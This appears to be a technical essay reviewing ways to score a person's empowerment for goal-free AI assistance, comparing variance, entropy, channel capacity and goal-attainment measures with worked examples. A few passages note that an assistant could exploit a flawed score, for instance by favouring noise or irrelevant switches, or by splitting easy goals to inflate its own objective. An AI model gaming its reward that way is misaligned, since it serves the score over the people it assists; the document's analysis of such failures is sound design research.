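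| Gusts | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.5 bits |

The gusts nearly double the variance and remove three quarters of the helmsman's influence.

A high signal-to-noise ratio makes the person's contribution easier to detect. With a noise variance of 100, raising the signal variance from 1 to 2 almost doubles the capacity but raises the total variance by only 1%. A variance estimate from ten rollouts has a typical error of 47%, so it would not detect a change that small.

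A strong signal doesn't compensate for uneven noise, though. Suppose the signal variance is 1,500 in two states, with a noise variance of 1 in one and 15 in the other. The total variances are 1,501 and 1,515, while the capacities are 5.28 and 3.33 bits, so the noisier state gets a slightly higher score despite having almost 2 bits less capacity.

Random rollouts usually don't show the full signal, because random pushes partly cancel out. The earlier random walk of 100 steps has a variance of 100, but someone who tosses a coin once and walks the same way for all 100 steps produces a variance of 10,000.

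In a linear system with one output, variance under random behaviour ranks the states correctly as long as the noise is equal across them. Over $T$ steps, the best plan produces a signal variance exactly $T$ times that of independent random actions with the same total power, and this factor is the same in every state.

Unstable machines can break the assumption of equal noise. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) observes that, in a linear approximation of a pendulum, the dynamics amplify random disturbances in the same way as the controls. Suppose the signal variance starts at 4 and the noise variance at 1, and one position triples the effect of every push and every disturbance. Both variances become nine times as large, so the total variance rises from 5 to 45, while the capacity stays at 1.16 bits. An assistant trained on variance could therefore favour an unstable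 position that gives the person no more control.

### Several dimensions

When the end state has several independent coordinates, capacity is the sum of one logarithm for each:

$$C = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P_i}{N_i}\right)$$

Total variance is a sum, so it doesn't reflect the diminishing returns in each logarithm. With a noise variance of 1 in each of two directions, signal variances of 9 and 1 carry 2.16 bits, while signal variances of 5 and 5 carry 2.58 bits. The total variance, including noise, is 12 in both cases. A craft that can move far sideways but hardly at all vertically would score the same on this measure as one that moves fairly well both ways.

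Total variance also doesn't reflect correlation. If the two coordinates with a signal variance of 5 always move together, the person controls only one direction, and the capacity drops from 2.58 to 1.73 bits while the total variance stays at 12.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) gives a better formula for sampled end states. It computes Gaussian empowerment as half the logarithm of the determinant of the end-state covariance matrix, maximised over the spread of the actions. The covariance matrix contains each coordinate's variance and how the coordinates vary together. Its determinant multiplies the variances along separate directions, whereas total variance adds them.

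A designer can use the same determinant with random rollouts, without the maximisation, for little extra computation. There must be more rollouts than coordinates, or the determinant is zero, and the method still assumes equal noise. But changing the units doesn't alter the ranking of states.

No fixed formula for spread can match capacity at every strength of action, because the ranking of states by capacity can change with that strength. Suppose state E multiplies the power of a person's actions by 8 in one direction and 1 in another, while state F multiplies it by 4 in both. The noise variance is 1 throughout, and the person can divide a fixed amount of power between the two directions.

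| Total power | Capacity in E | Capacity in F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 10 | 3.98 bits | 4.39 bits |

With little power, the best plan in E puts all the power into the stronger direction. With more power, the weaker direction becomes worth using too, and F's balance between the two directions becomes an advantage. Random actions that are equally strong in both directions always produce a larger total variance in E, so variance ranks the two states correctly at low power and incorrectly at high power.

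### Estimating the missing term

A designer can correct for uneven noise by estimating the term that spread measures leave out, which is the entropy that remains in the outcome once the action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a reward that increases with the entropy of the next state and decreases with this remaining entropy.

For variance, a simple approach is to run each sampled action sequence twice, with fresh randomness the second time. Half the average squared difference between the paired end positions estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the part that depends on the actions. On the ice, the noise variance is 5.25 and the remainder is zero. On dry ground, the noise variance is zero and the remainder is 1.25, so dry ground now correctly ranks above the ice.

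This doubles the number of rollouts and requires a simulator that can repeat a sequence exactly. It can also underestimate the control of a person who reacts to what happens. A gust that pushes a boat off course counts as noise when the simulator replays fixed commands, even if a helmsman would steer back. To account for this, the simulator would have to replay ways of reacting rather than fixed commands.

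### What the pendulum comparison shows

Du and colleagues' main evidence that variance can substitute for empowerment is a pair of maps for a pendulum. One shows their measure at each combination of angle and speed, and the other shows the pendulum's known empowerment. Both peak where the pendulum is upright and are comparatively low where it has too little energy to swing over the top.

Those features matter most for keeping a pendulum balanced, and a training signal can be useful without reproducing exact values. But the comparison is visual, with no correlation or share of states in the wrong order, and it covers one system with two state variables.

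The pendulum is also a weak test of the assumption about noise. Small differences in motion grow quickly near the upright position, so variance would be high there whether the differences came from the motor or from outside disturbances. If the rollouts contained no randomness apart from the choice of actions, the maps can't show how the measure handles noise.

A pendulum's empowerment map also depends on the motor's power limit, so a match at one limit doesn't guarantee a match at another. When Salge and colleagues raised the limit, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and in some settings the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to all the relevant positions, so balancing at the top is less of an advantage.

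Three of the four reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison with true empowerment or a fuller account of what variance measures. One thought the paper overstated its case by calling the method an application of empowerment, because the measure is so far from the original definition. Du and colleagues responded with the pendulum maps and with the grid trials that compared variance with the count.

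After this reply, one reviewer found the grid results convincing and raised their score. Another accepted the reply but said it was still unclear how the method would extend to more complex state spaces. A third still favoured publication but lowered their score slightly, because the lack of a more rigorous study seemed a bigger problem in hindsight.

The third reviewer's concern seems justified. The grid trials compare how well two assistants perform, rather than how the two measures score the same states. They also treat the logarithm of the number of reachable end states as true empowerment, which is correct only without randomness. The trials are useful evidence that variance can work in a simple setting, but they don't test it under noise.

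Studies of other approximations show that a good match on one system may not carry over to others. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) also compared its pendulum map with one computed from a known model. The maps looked similar, and training on the estimated values made the pendulum swing up and balance. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) then tested earlier variational methods on several systems. Their estimates converged to the true map in simple cases, but not in more complicated ones.

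### A check on a small version of the task

A designer can test a substitute directly by making the task small enough to compute empowerment exactly:

1. Reduce the task until a program can list every action sequence. Three actions and four steps give only 81 sequences.
2. Calculate the end-state distribution for each sequence, and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from each state. Every sequence needs a starting probability above zero, because the algorithm can't raise a probability from zero.
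3. Score the same states with the substitute, using the same simulated behaviour and number of rollouts as in training.
4. For each pair of states, check whether the two scores agree on which is higher. Pay most attention to pairs that the assistant would actually choose between.
5. Add randomness that the person can't control to some of the states, and repeat the comparison. Adding it to all of them equally could leave the ranking unchanged and hide the problem.

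In step 5, the simplest form of randomness is a shove after the person's last action. It can only make the results of their choices harder to tell apart, so empowerment can't rise, and a substitute that does rise is rewarding noise.

In continuous tasks, the exact calculation requires dividing the space into boxes, which can distort the result. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 at a time along a line, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. It can reach two boxes from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, although it has the same control in both places. Boxes that are too narrow also distort the result, for the same reason as when counting end states. The designer should fix the boxes in advance, use the same ones for all states, and repeat the check with a different box size.

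A corridor is small enough to check by hand. A person can step left, stay put or step right, and the horizon is one step. The simulated person chooses each action with equal probability. In the noisy version, a shove then moves the person one cell left a quarter of the time and one cell right another quarter.

| | Without shoves | With shoves |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 0.75 bits |
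| End-state count | 3 | 5 |
| End-state entropy | 1.58 bits | 2.13 bits |
| End-state variance | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Entropy minus the entropy left once the action is known | 1.58 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Variance minus noise variance | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The shoves remove more than half of the person's empowerment, yet all three spread measures rise. Subtracting the entropy that remains once the person's actions are known corrects this and gives 0.63 bits. This is slightly below empowerment because the simulated person sometimes stays put, whereas influence over the outcome is greatest when the person uses only left and right.

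Subtracting the noise variance stops the score from rising with the shoves but doesn't make it fall, so an assistant would have no reason to protect the person from them. Using the ratio of total variance to noise variance, as the Gaussian formula does, gives 0.61 bits with the shoves. Without them the noise variance is zero and the ratio is infinite, so a designer who uses the ratio has to add a small fixed amount of noise to every state.

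## Scoring how well a person could reach each of many goals

Spread measures have trouble with noise because they record where a person ends up, but not whether the person was trying to get there. Measures of goal reachability simulate the attempt itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of possible goals. A goal is a condition such as "the person is in the kitchen", so it corresponds to a set of states.
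2. Choose a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule for acting that takes a goal as an input. One such rule covers the pursuit of every goal in the set.
3. For each goal, compute the probability that the person would reach it from the state in question.
4. Combine these probabilities into one number.

Goal inference also uses goal-specific policies. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot that doesn't know its partner's goal has a finite list of candidate goals and, for each one, a "policy bank" of several realistic ways a person might pursue it. A designer could reuse such a bank to score each goal's reachability by averaging the success rates of the policies for that goal.

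### Deliberate pursuit and random rollouts

A random rollout rarely gets to a place that takes sustained effort to reach, so a wall 60 cells from the start barely changed the count or the entropy in the earlier random walk. If each of the 101 places the person could choose to go is treated as a goal, a simulated person who deliberately heads for one gets there every time when there is no wall. Adding the wall cuts the success rate for 20 of the 101 goals from 100% to zero.

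Measuring how often a person reaches a goal they are trying to reach also distinguishes control from luck. In the earlier example, a person on ice who tries to reach any particular cell succeeds one time in eight, while a person on dry ground can reach each of four cells every time they try. Unlike the spread measures, these success rates show that only the person on dry ground can choose where they end up.

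This calculation can take much less computation than exact empowerment. For a single goal, a program can start at the last step and work backwards, which gives the success probability from every state in one pass. With 200 states, 200 goals, 6 actions and 10 steps, scoring all 200 states means evaluating 2.4 million combinations, while Blahut–Arimoto would have to consider 60 million action sequences to score one state. However, the backward pass only works if a program can list all the states, so larger tasks need goal-conditioned models learned from data.

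### Goal-attainment capability

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, give the most developed version of this approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They define a person's goal-attainment capability for a goal $g$ in a state $s$ as

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in } s \text{ without reaching } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

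Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $s'$ is the next state if the person pursues $g$ while everyone else, including the assistant, acts as the model predicts. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced slightly for each step the person takes.

Suppose a person stands at a closed door and wants to be in the room behind it. The door opens 80% of the time and otherwise jams permanently, and walking through it takes one more step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the capability is 1 in the room and 0.95 in the open doorway. At the closed door it is $0.95 \times (0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0) = 0.72$. Without discounting, it would be 0.8.

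Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions. Capability should depend only on what could happen and how likely it is. It should be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, 1 once they have reached it, and less than 1 before that. It should also be determined by the capabilities one step later, and rise when any of those rises. These conditions allow a designer to transform the numbers before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest version, which they acknowledge is a pragmatic choice. The result is a cross between relative reachability and attainable utility, which come from research on the side effects of AI systems.

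### Three ways to combine the probabilities

Individual power is Heitzig and Potham's way of combining a person's capabilities into one score:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ determines how much the score favours reliable goals over unreliable ones. Two simpler options are to count the goals whose success probability exceeds a threshold, or to take the mean probability. Suppose there are ten possible goals. In one state, the person can reach four of them 90% of the time and the other six never. In another, they can reach each of the ten 30% of the time.

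| | Four goals at 90% | Ten goals at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Goals with any chance of success | 4 | 10 |
| Goals with more than a 50% chance | 4 | 0 |
| Mean success probability | 36% | 30% |
| Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ | 1.70 bits | −0.15 bits |

Individual power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.81) = \log_2 3.24$ in the first state and $\log_2(10 \times 0.09) = \log_2 0.9$ in the second.

A threshold count is easy to explain, but the table shows that its ranking can depend entirely on the threshold. It is also a poor training signal, because with a threshold of 50%, an assistant would gain nothing by raising the person's chance of reaching a goal from 5% to 45%, or from 55% to 99%.

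The mean is the probability that a person with a randomly chosen goal would succeed. It is easy to estimate by simulating many attempts, each with a randomly chosen goal, and taking the fraction that succeed. For a fixed set of goals, the mean ranks states in the same order as individual power with $\zeta = 1$ and the same discounting.

Ignoring discounting, each term in the sum with $\zeta = 2$ is the probability of succeeding in two independent attempts. If every goal's success probability is halved, it therefore takes four times as many goals to reach the same score. The exponent can also change which state ranks higher. If the ten goals had a 50% chance each, they would score higher than the four at 90% when the exponent is below about 1.56, and lower when it is above that.

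When a designer estimates individual power from simulated attempts, squaring the estimated probability of reaching a goal gives too high a figure on average. With ten attempts per goal, the average sum for the ten goals at 30% would be 1.11 instead of 0.9, which raises the estimate of individual power from −0.15 bits to about +0.15. The four goals at 90% would barely change, so the error favours unreliable goals. The designer can avoid it by replacing the squared success rate with $k(k-1)/(n(n-1))$, where $k$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts.

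The table has a negative score because the example leaves out Heitzig and Potham's coverage requirement, under which every state must satisfy at least one goal. With coverage, the person's current state contributes a capability of 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the score can't be negative. Adding one satisfied goal to each state in the table raises the scores to 2.08 and 0.93 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the coverage requirement and don't count any goal as reached at the start, so their scores can be negative.

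### Why the formula has an exponent and a logarithm

The formula for individual power also follows from a list of conditions, and each one determines part of it.

Four of the conditions on the score explain why it is a sum. The names of the goals shouldn't matter, and improving any capability should raise the score. A goal the person can't reach should add nothing. If the person has the same capability for some goal in two states, that goal shouldn't affect which state scores higher. Together, these conditions require applying the same transformation to each capability, adding up the results, and possibly transforming the total.

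Another condition is that discounting all capabilities by the same factor shouldn't change which of two states scores higher. The transformation must then be a power, $C^\zeta$.

The exponent $\zeta$ must exceed 1 to satisfy what Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference. This condition requires the score to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person can reach one goal 40% of the time and another 60% of the time, and an assistant changes these to 30% and 70%. With $\zeta = 1$, the sum stays at 1. With $\zeta = 2$, it rises from 0.52 to 0.58.

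*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, gives a more intuitive example. One person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. With $\zeta = 1$, both have 1 bit of power, because four goals with a 50% chance of success add up to the same total as two with a 100% chance. With $\zeta = 2$, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has 0 bits.

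The coin tosses make a good case for reliability preference, but the condition is more debatable. In the example with 40% and 60%, the assistant makes things worse for anyone whose actual goal is the harder one. Heitzig and Potham take the opposite approach when they combine several people's scores, using a formula that favours moving power from the stronger to the weaker.

The logarithm comes from requiring that the scores of two unrelated situations add up. If a person can choose among four outcomes in one and eight in the other, there are 32 combinations, and the scores add to $2 + 3 = 5$ bits. The proof assumes that the capability for a pair of goals is the product of the two separate capabilities, which is exact only without discounting. (If the person reaches both goals after one step, the pair should be discounted once, but the product discounts it twice.) This limitation doesn't affect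 how one person's states rank, because taking a logarithm never changes their order.

These conditions allow any exponent $\zeta$ above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Suppose a person makes a single choice, and each possible outcome satisfies exactly one of four goals. A person with full control scores 2 bits, and one who gets the same outcome whatever they do scores 0. If the outcome is pure chance, each goal has a capability of 25% and the score is $2(1-\zeta)$ bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret full control as the person having all the power and pure chance as nature having all of it, so they think the two scores should be equally far from zero, which requires $\zeta = 2$.

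I don't find the symmetry argument very persuasive. The symmetry depends on negative scores, which the coverage requirement rules out, and it doesn't show how much variety people would give up for reliability. It seems safer to treat 2 as a default and check whether the choice between two designs changes at 1.5 or 3.

### What limited rationality changes

Empowerment assumes that a person can use every option perfectly. Individual power uses whatever model of the person the designer supplies, so it can account for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that decides how many options to offer.

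The person in their example follows a Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but never certain. A parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfection. If there are $k$ options and each leads to a different goal, the person picks the one they want with probability

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}$$

Individual power is then

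$$I(k) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}$$

The first term rises with the number of options and the second falls. The total is highest at

$$k \approx \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives about 6 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
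| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, while one that maximised individual power would stop at six. This limit comes from both the exponent $\zeta$ and the person's mistakes. With $\zeta = 1$, each extra option would still raise the score, but by less and less, and the score would level off at 2.89 bits.

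The preferred number of options is very sensitive to the estimate of $\beta$. It is about 2 for $\beta = 1$ and about 19 for $\beta = 3$. If an assistant assumed $\beta = 3$ when the true value was 2, it would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the right one only 29% of the time. Their actual individual power would be 0.69 bits, compared with 1.09 bits if the assistant had offered six options.

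The result also applies only to a single flat list. Under the same model, without discounting, a flat list of 36 options scores 0.13 bits, while six groups of six score 1.02 bits. A designer who wants to offer many options could therefore group them instead of removing some.

The same reasoning can favour asking for confirmation. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do A or B, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If they don't confirm their choice, they start again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot acts immediately and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation lowers this slightly, because it causes more restarts and delays.

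### How individual power compares with capacity in one step

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice without discounting, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. They assume that each possible outcome is a separate goal, that $\zeta$ is 1, and that the person always chooses the best action for their goal.

The proof adds up the highest probability with which the person can bring about each outcome. Individual power is $\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is this sum. Dividing each probability by $Z$ gives a distribution over outcomes. No action can make any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as it is under this distribution, so no action's outcome distribution diverges from it by more than $\log_2 Z$ bits. Capacity can't exceed the largest of these divergences, so it is at most individual power.

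The two-button example from earlier shows when the result holds and when it fails. If each button gives the wrong outcome 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits and individual power is $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ bits. If instead the buttons are perfect but the person presses the wrong one 10% of the time, individual power is still 0.85 bits, because the person's chance of success is the same. Empowerment doesn't count the person's mistakes, so it rises to 1 bit and exceeds individual power.

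An exponent above 1 can also reverse the inequality, even if the person never makes a mistake. On the ice, where there are eight equally likely outcomes, empowerment is 0 and individual power with $\zeta = 2$ is −3 bits. What Heitzig and Potham prove for larger exponents is that individual power is at least as large as a version of capacity with a penalty for noise:

$$\max_{p(a)} \bigl[\, I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)\,H(S \mid A) \,\bigr]$$

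In this formula, $I(A;S)$ is mutual information. With $\zeta = 2$, the penalty is all the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, a term that spread measures leave out. Heitzig and Potham expect similar results for longer sequences of choices but haven't proved them.

### Choosing the goals

Individual power depends on which goals the designer includes, and duplicate goals inflate it. Suppose an assistant can unlock either the kitchen or the garden. If each counts as one goal, unlocking either gives the person the same score. If the list describes being in the kitchen in four ways, unlocking the kitchen scores 2 bits more than unlocking the garden, and the assistant will always choose it. Duplicating every goal the same number of times would be harmless, because it would add the same amount to every score.

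A designer can correct for this by giving each description of the kitchen a quarter of the weight, but someone then has to decide which goals are really the same. Heitzig and Potham suggest weights for a different purpose. The assistant could update them as it learns what a person wants, which would put it somewhere between goal-free assistance and goal inference.

If every state is a separate goal, the score depends on how detailed the states are, though this choice may seem more neutral. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper warns that such goals cause problems when a designer refines the model. Suppose a person can reach a street corner 90% of the time, and the designer adds a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green. The corner becomes two goals at 45% each. With $\zeta = 2$, its contribution to the sum falls from 0.81 to 0.405, although the person can still reach the corner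 just as often. If the designer adds the light to every state, each score falls by 1 bit. Defining the goal as "at the corner, whatever the light" avoids the problem.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose deriving the goals from the model automatically. In a world where each state can be reached by only one path, every state becomes a goal, and the score follows from a single recursion:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^\zeta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{aiming for } s')^\zeta\; 2^{I(s')}$$

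A person who can reliably choose between two options at each of two steps can reach $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ goals, or 2.81 bits without discounting, where the 1 represents the current state. This calculation is faster because the program doesn't have to go through the goals one by one.

The same formula works when paths rejoin, but it counts each path as a separate goal. On an open grid with five actions, a person can reach only 13 cells within two steps, but the formula counts 31 paths, including the one with no steps. The designer no longer has to write a list of goals, but the formula counts each place once for every path to it.

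### The evidence so far

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Their earlier paper tested a slightly different version of the score in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. It learned in two phases:

1. It learned how the person would act for each possible goal.
2. It learned the person's capabilities, the resulting score and its own policy together.

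In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the score can produce useful help in a simple case. But the experiment had only one person and one layout, and it didn't compare the score with a measure that takes less compute, such as counting reachable cells, which would also have favoured opening the door.

It is also unclear how well the method would scale. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy and the person's capabilities depend on each other. They also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people, which would make the assistant's scores too optimistic.

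They have announced a companion paper on estimating the scores at scale and testing them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have announced another, on how a robot that maximises capability could game its own set of goals, and on a possible solution. Neither paper appears to have been released as a preprint. Until they are, a designer should probably set the goals before training and prevent the assistant from changing them, because the assistant could otherwise raise its score by splitting easy goals into several.

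## When goal reachability and channel capacity disagree

Individual power depends on a list of goals, while empowerment doesn't refer to goals at all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two through goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the trajectory that results:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

Here $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the trajectory, the whole sequence of states. Goal revelation measures how much an observer would learn about the person's goal from watching the trajectory. With four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the trajectory always identifies the goal, revelation is 2 bits, and if it only narrows the goal to two, revelation is 1 bit.

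Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out the derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code, while one of them directed the work and revised the prose. The paper is a preprint, so its results need more checking than usual. Checking them is easier because the main result combines two established theorems and the examples are small enough to work by hand.

### From reaching goals to having influence

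The main result puts four quantities in order:

$$\text{floor from individual power} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{information from actual behaviour} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

All four refer to a window with a fixed number of steps, during which the person keeps the same goal.

To get the floor, imagine a watcher who always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory achieved. The guess is right every time the person succeeds, so a high success rate leaves little uncertainty about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, turns this into a number. With $N$ goals and individual power $I$, the floor is

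$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N}$$

where $e$ is the highest error rate the watcher could have and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as in the two-button example. The floor is zero if individual power is zero or negative. If a person can reach each of four goals 90% of the time, and the exponent in individual power is 1, then $e$ is 10% and the floor is 1.37 bits. With an exponent of 2, $e$ rises to 19% and the floor drops to 1.00 bit. The floor is still valid, but it is looser because squaring the probabilities understates how often the person succeeds.

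The floor assumes that the goals are equally likely, that none is achieved at the start, and that no trajectory achieves more than one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues meet the last condition by counting only the first goal reached in a window. Someone who walks through the kitchen to get to the garden is then counted as failing to reach it, which makes the floor lower than it could be.

The next inequality holds because, if the assistant doesn't know the goal, the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than those actions put into it. Ordinary mutual information would overstate that amount because it also counts actions that respond to the trajectory without influencing it, such as calling out the result of a coin flip after watching the coin land. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which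 counts only the effect of actions on later states. This closed-loop version of effective empowerment equals goal revelation when the person follows a fixed rule for each goal, and exceeds it when they also act randomly in ways that affect later states.

Empowerment comes last because it is the maximum over every way of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

This order is consistent with the proof in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that individual power can be at least as large as empowerment, because the order implies only that the floor cannot exceed empowerment, not that individual power cannot. In the two-button example, with buttons that work 90% of the time, individual power is 0.85 bits, while the floor, goal revelation, the information from actual behaviour and empowerment are all 0.53 bits.

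The inequalities don't hold in reverse. A person can have high empowerment without revealing anything about their goal, and someone who reveals their goal completely may still never achieve it.

### A board of irrelevant switches

A person stands in a hall with four rooms off it and seven on/off switches on the wall. They want to enter one of the rooms, and the switches don't affect any of their goals. An assistant can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both. The window is three steps long.

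If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, because they can flip one of the seven or none. Trying a door has the same effect as doing nothing. Over three steps there are $8^3 = 512$ possible trajectories, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 trajectories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches by a margin of 5.3 bits and leave the person unable to enter any room.

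Spread measures have the same flaw. In three steps, the person can change none, one, two or three of the seven switches, which gives $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ end states. With working doors, there are only five end states, the hall and the four rooms.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| End-state count | 64 (6 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
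| End-state entropy, random actions | 5.11 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can reach | 0 | 4 |

The entropy row assumes the person chooses at random among twelve actions: four doors, seven switches and waiting. The world itself is deterministic, so the noise corrections described earlier wouldn't change any of these rankings.

Fewer than seven switches can cause the problem. With four rooms and three steps, two switches are enough to score higher than the doors on empowerment over the whole trajectory, and three are enough on the end-state count. In general, with $m$ switches, $N$ rooms and $T$ steps, empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ for the switches and $\log_2(NT+1)$ for the doors. Empowerment for the switches grows in proportion to the number of steps, much faster than for the doors. With 100 switches, four rooms and 10 steps, the switches would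 score 66.6 bits and the doors 5.4.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think real situations are often like this, because people's goals are less detailed than the world. Someone who wants a clean room, for example, doesn't care where each speck of dust ends up.

Scoring whole trajectories instead of end states does solve a different problem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives cases in which two states have the same end-state empowerment at every horizon, although one offers more control over what happens along the way, and suggests that measuring capacity over trajectories might account for them. Suppose a person chooses between two shops and then eats at one of two restaurants. In one town each shop leads to a different restaurant, while in another either shop leads to either restaurant. Both towns offer two possible places after each step, so end-state empowerment is 1 bit in both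 at either horizon. Counting whole trajectories gives 1 bit in the first town and 2 bits in the second, which reflects the extra choice. But scoring trajectories makes the switch-board problem worse. The gap between the switches and the doors grows from 3.7 bits for end states to 5.3 bits for trajectories, because the order in which the person flips the switches now counts too.

Effective empowerment does better in this example, as long as the person keeps trying the doors. When only the switches work, their actions have no effect, so effective empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 2 bits when the doors work. But it could reach 9 bits if the person stopped trying the doors and flipped switches at random.

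*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, for a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of a person's average reward over their possible objectives. The proof models the person as noisily rational and assumes that every state is reachable and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The switch board violates the last assumption, since all of the person's possible objectives depend on the rooms and none on the switches.

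The example depends on the assistant having to choose between the switches and the doors. If it could make both work, maximising empowerment would give the person the doors as well. The danger is greatest where the assistant has to divide something limited, such as time or screen space, between options people use and options they don't.

Individual power avoids the mistake only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. If every state were a goal, the person could reliably reach 64 goals with the switches and 5 with the doors, so individual power without discounting would also be higher with the switches, at 6 bits compared with 2.32. Leaving the switches out of the state would correct empowerment, which would then be 0 bits with the switches and 3.70 with the doors. Either way, someone has to decide that the switches don't matter. A list of goals makes this decision easier to see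 and challenge than a list of state variables does.

### Rewired controls

Now suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two outcomes, and their controls deliver the one they want 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the controls fail in a way that looks the same whichever outcome the person wanted. A watcher learns the goal in 90% of cases and nothing in the others, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

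If someone swaps the wires, a person who tries for either outcome gets the other 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal from the trajectory just as often, by inferring that the person wanted the outcome that didn't happen.

| | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Success rate | 90% | 0% |
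| Individual power, exponent 1 | 0.85 bits | minus infinity |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment doesn't change, because it depends on how distinct the results of the actions are, not on which action produces which result. The end-state count, entropy and variance don't change either, because the person ends up in the same places just as often. An assistant trained on any of these scores would therefore not be rewarded for correcting the wiring.

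Success falls to zero because the original controls never produced the wrong outcome. If each button had instead produced the other button's outcome 10% of the time, as in the two-button example, swapping them would cut the success rate from 90% to 10%, while goal revelation would stay at 0.53 bits.

The comparison assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons after the swap. In practice they would probably notice, press the opposite button and succeed 90% of the time again. The harm from the rewiring therefore depends on how easily people can adapt.

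In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already made a similar point about keyboards. Rearranging the keys at random preserves the information that passes from keypresses to typed characters but makes typing much harder. They assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, so they add a second term to the score, the mutual information between the current state and the person's command. This term is high when people use a variety of commands overall but respond consistently to each situation.

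Reddy and colleagues tested this score with 12 people who moved a cursor using a mouse that steered in a rotated direction. A program searched for the angle of rotation with the highest score. It usually settled on either no rotation or about 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move in the opposite direction to the mouse. People reached their targets faster with the chosen angle than with random ones. An inverted mouse is a mild case of rewired controls, and the program sometimes chose it because people could learn to reverse their movements. A score that couldn't distinguish a normal keyboard from one with all its keys rearranged would be less reassuring.

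They also applied the score to recordings of people using existing interfaces for typing, controlling simulated robots and playing a video game. The score's rank correlation with task success averaged 0.43. This makes the score useful when no one knows what the user wants, but it could still rank many interfaces wrongly.

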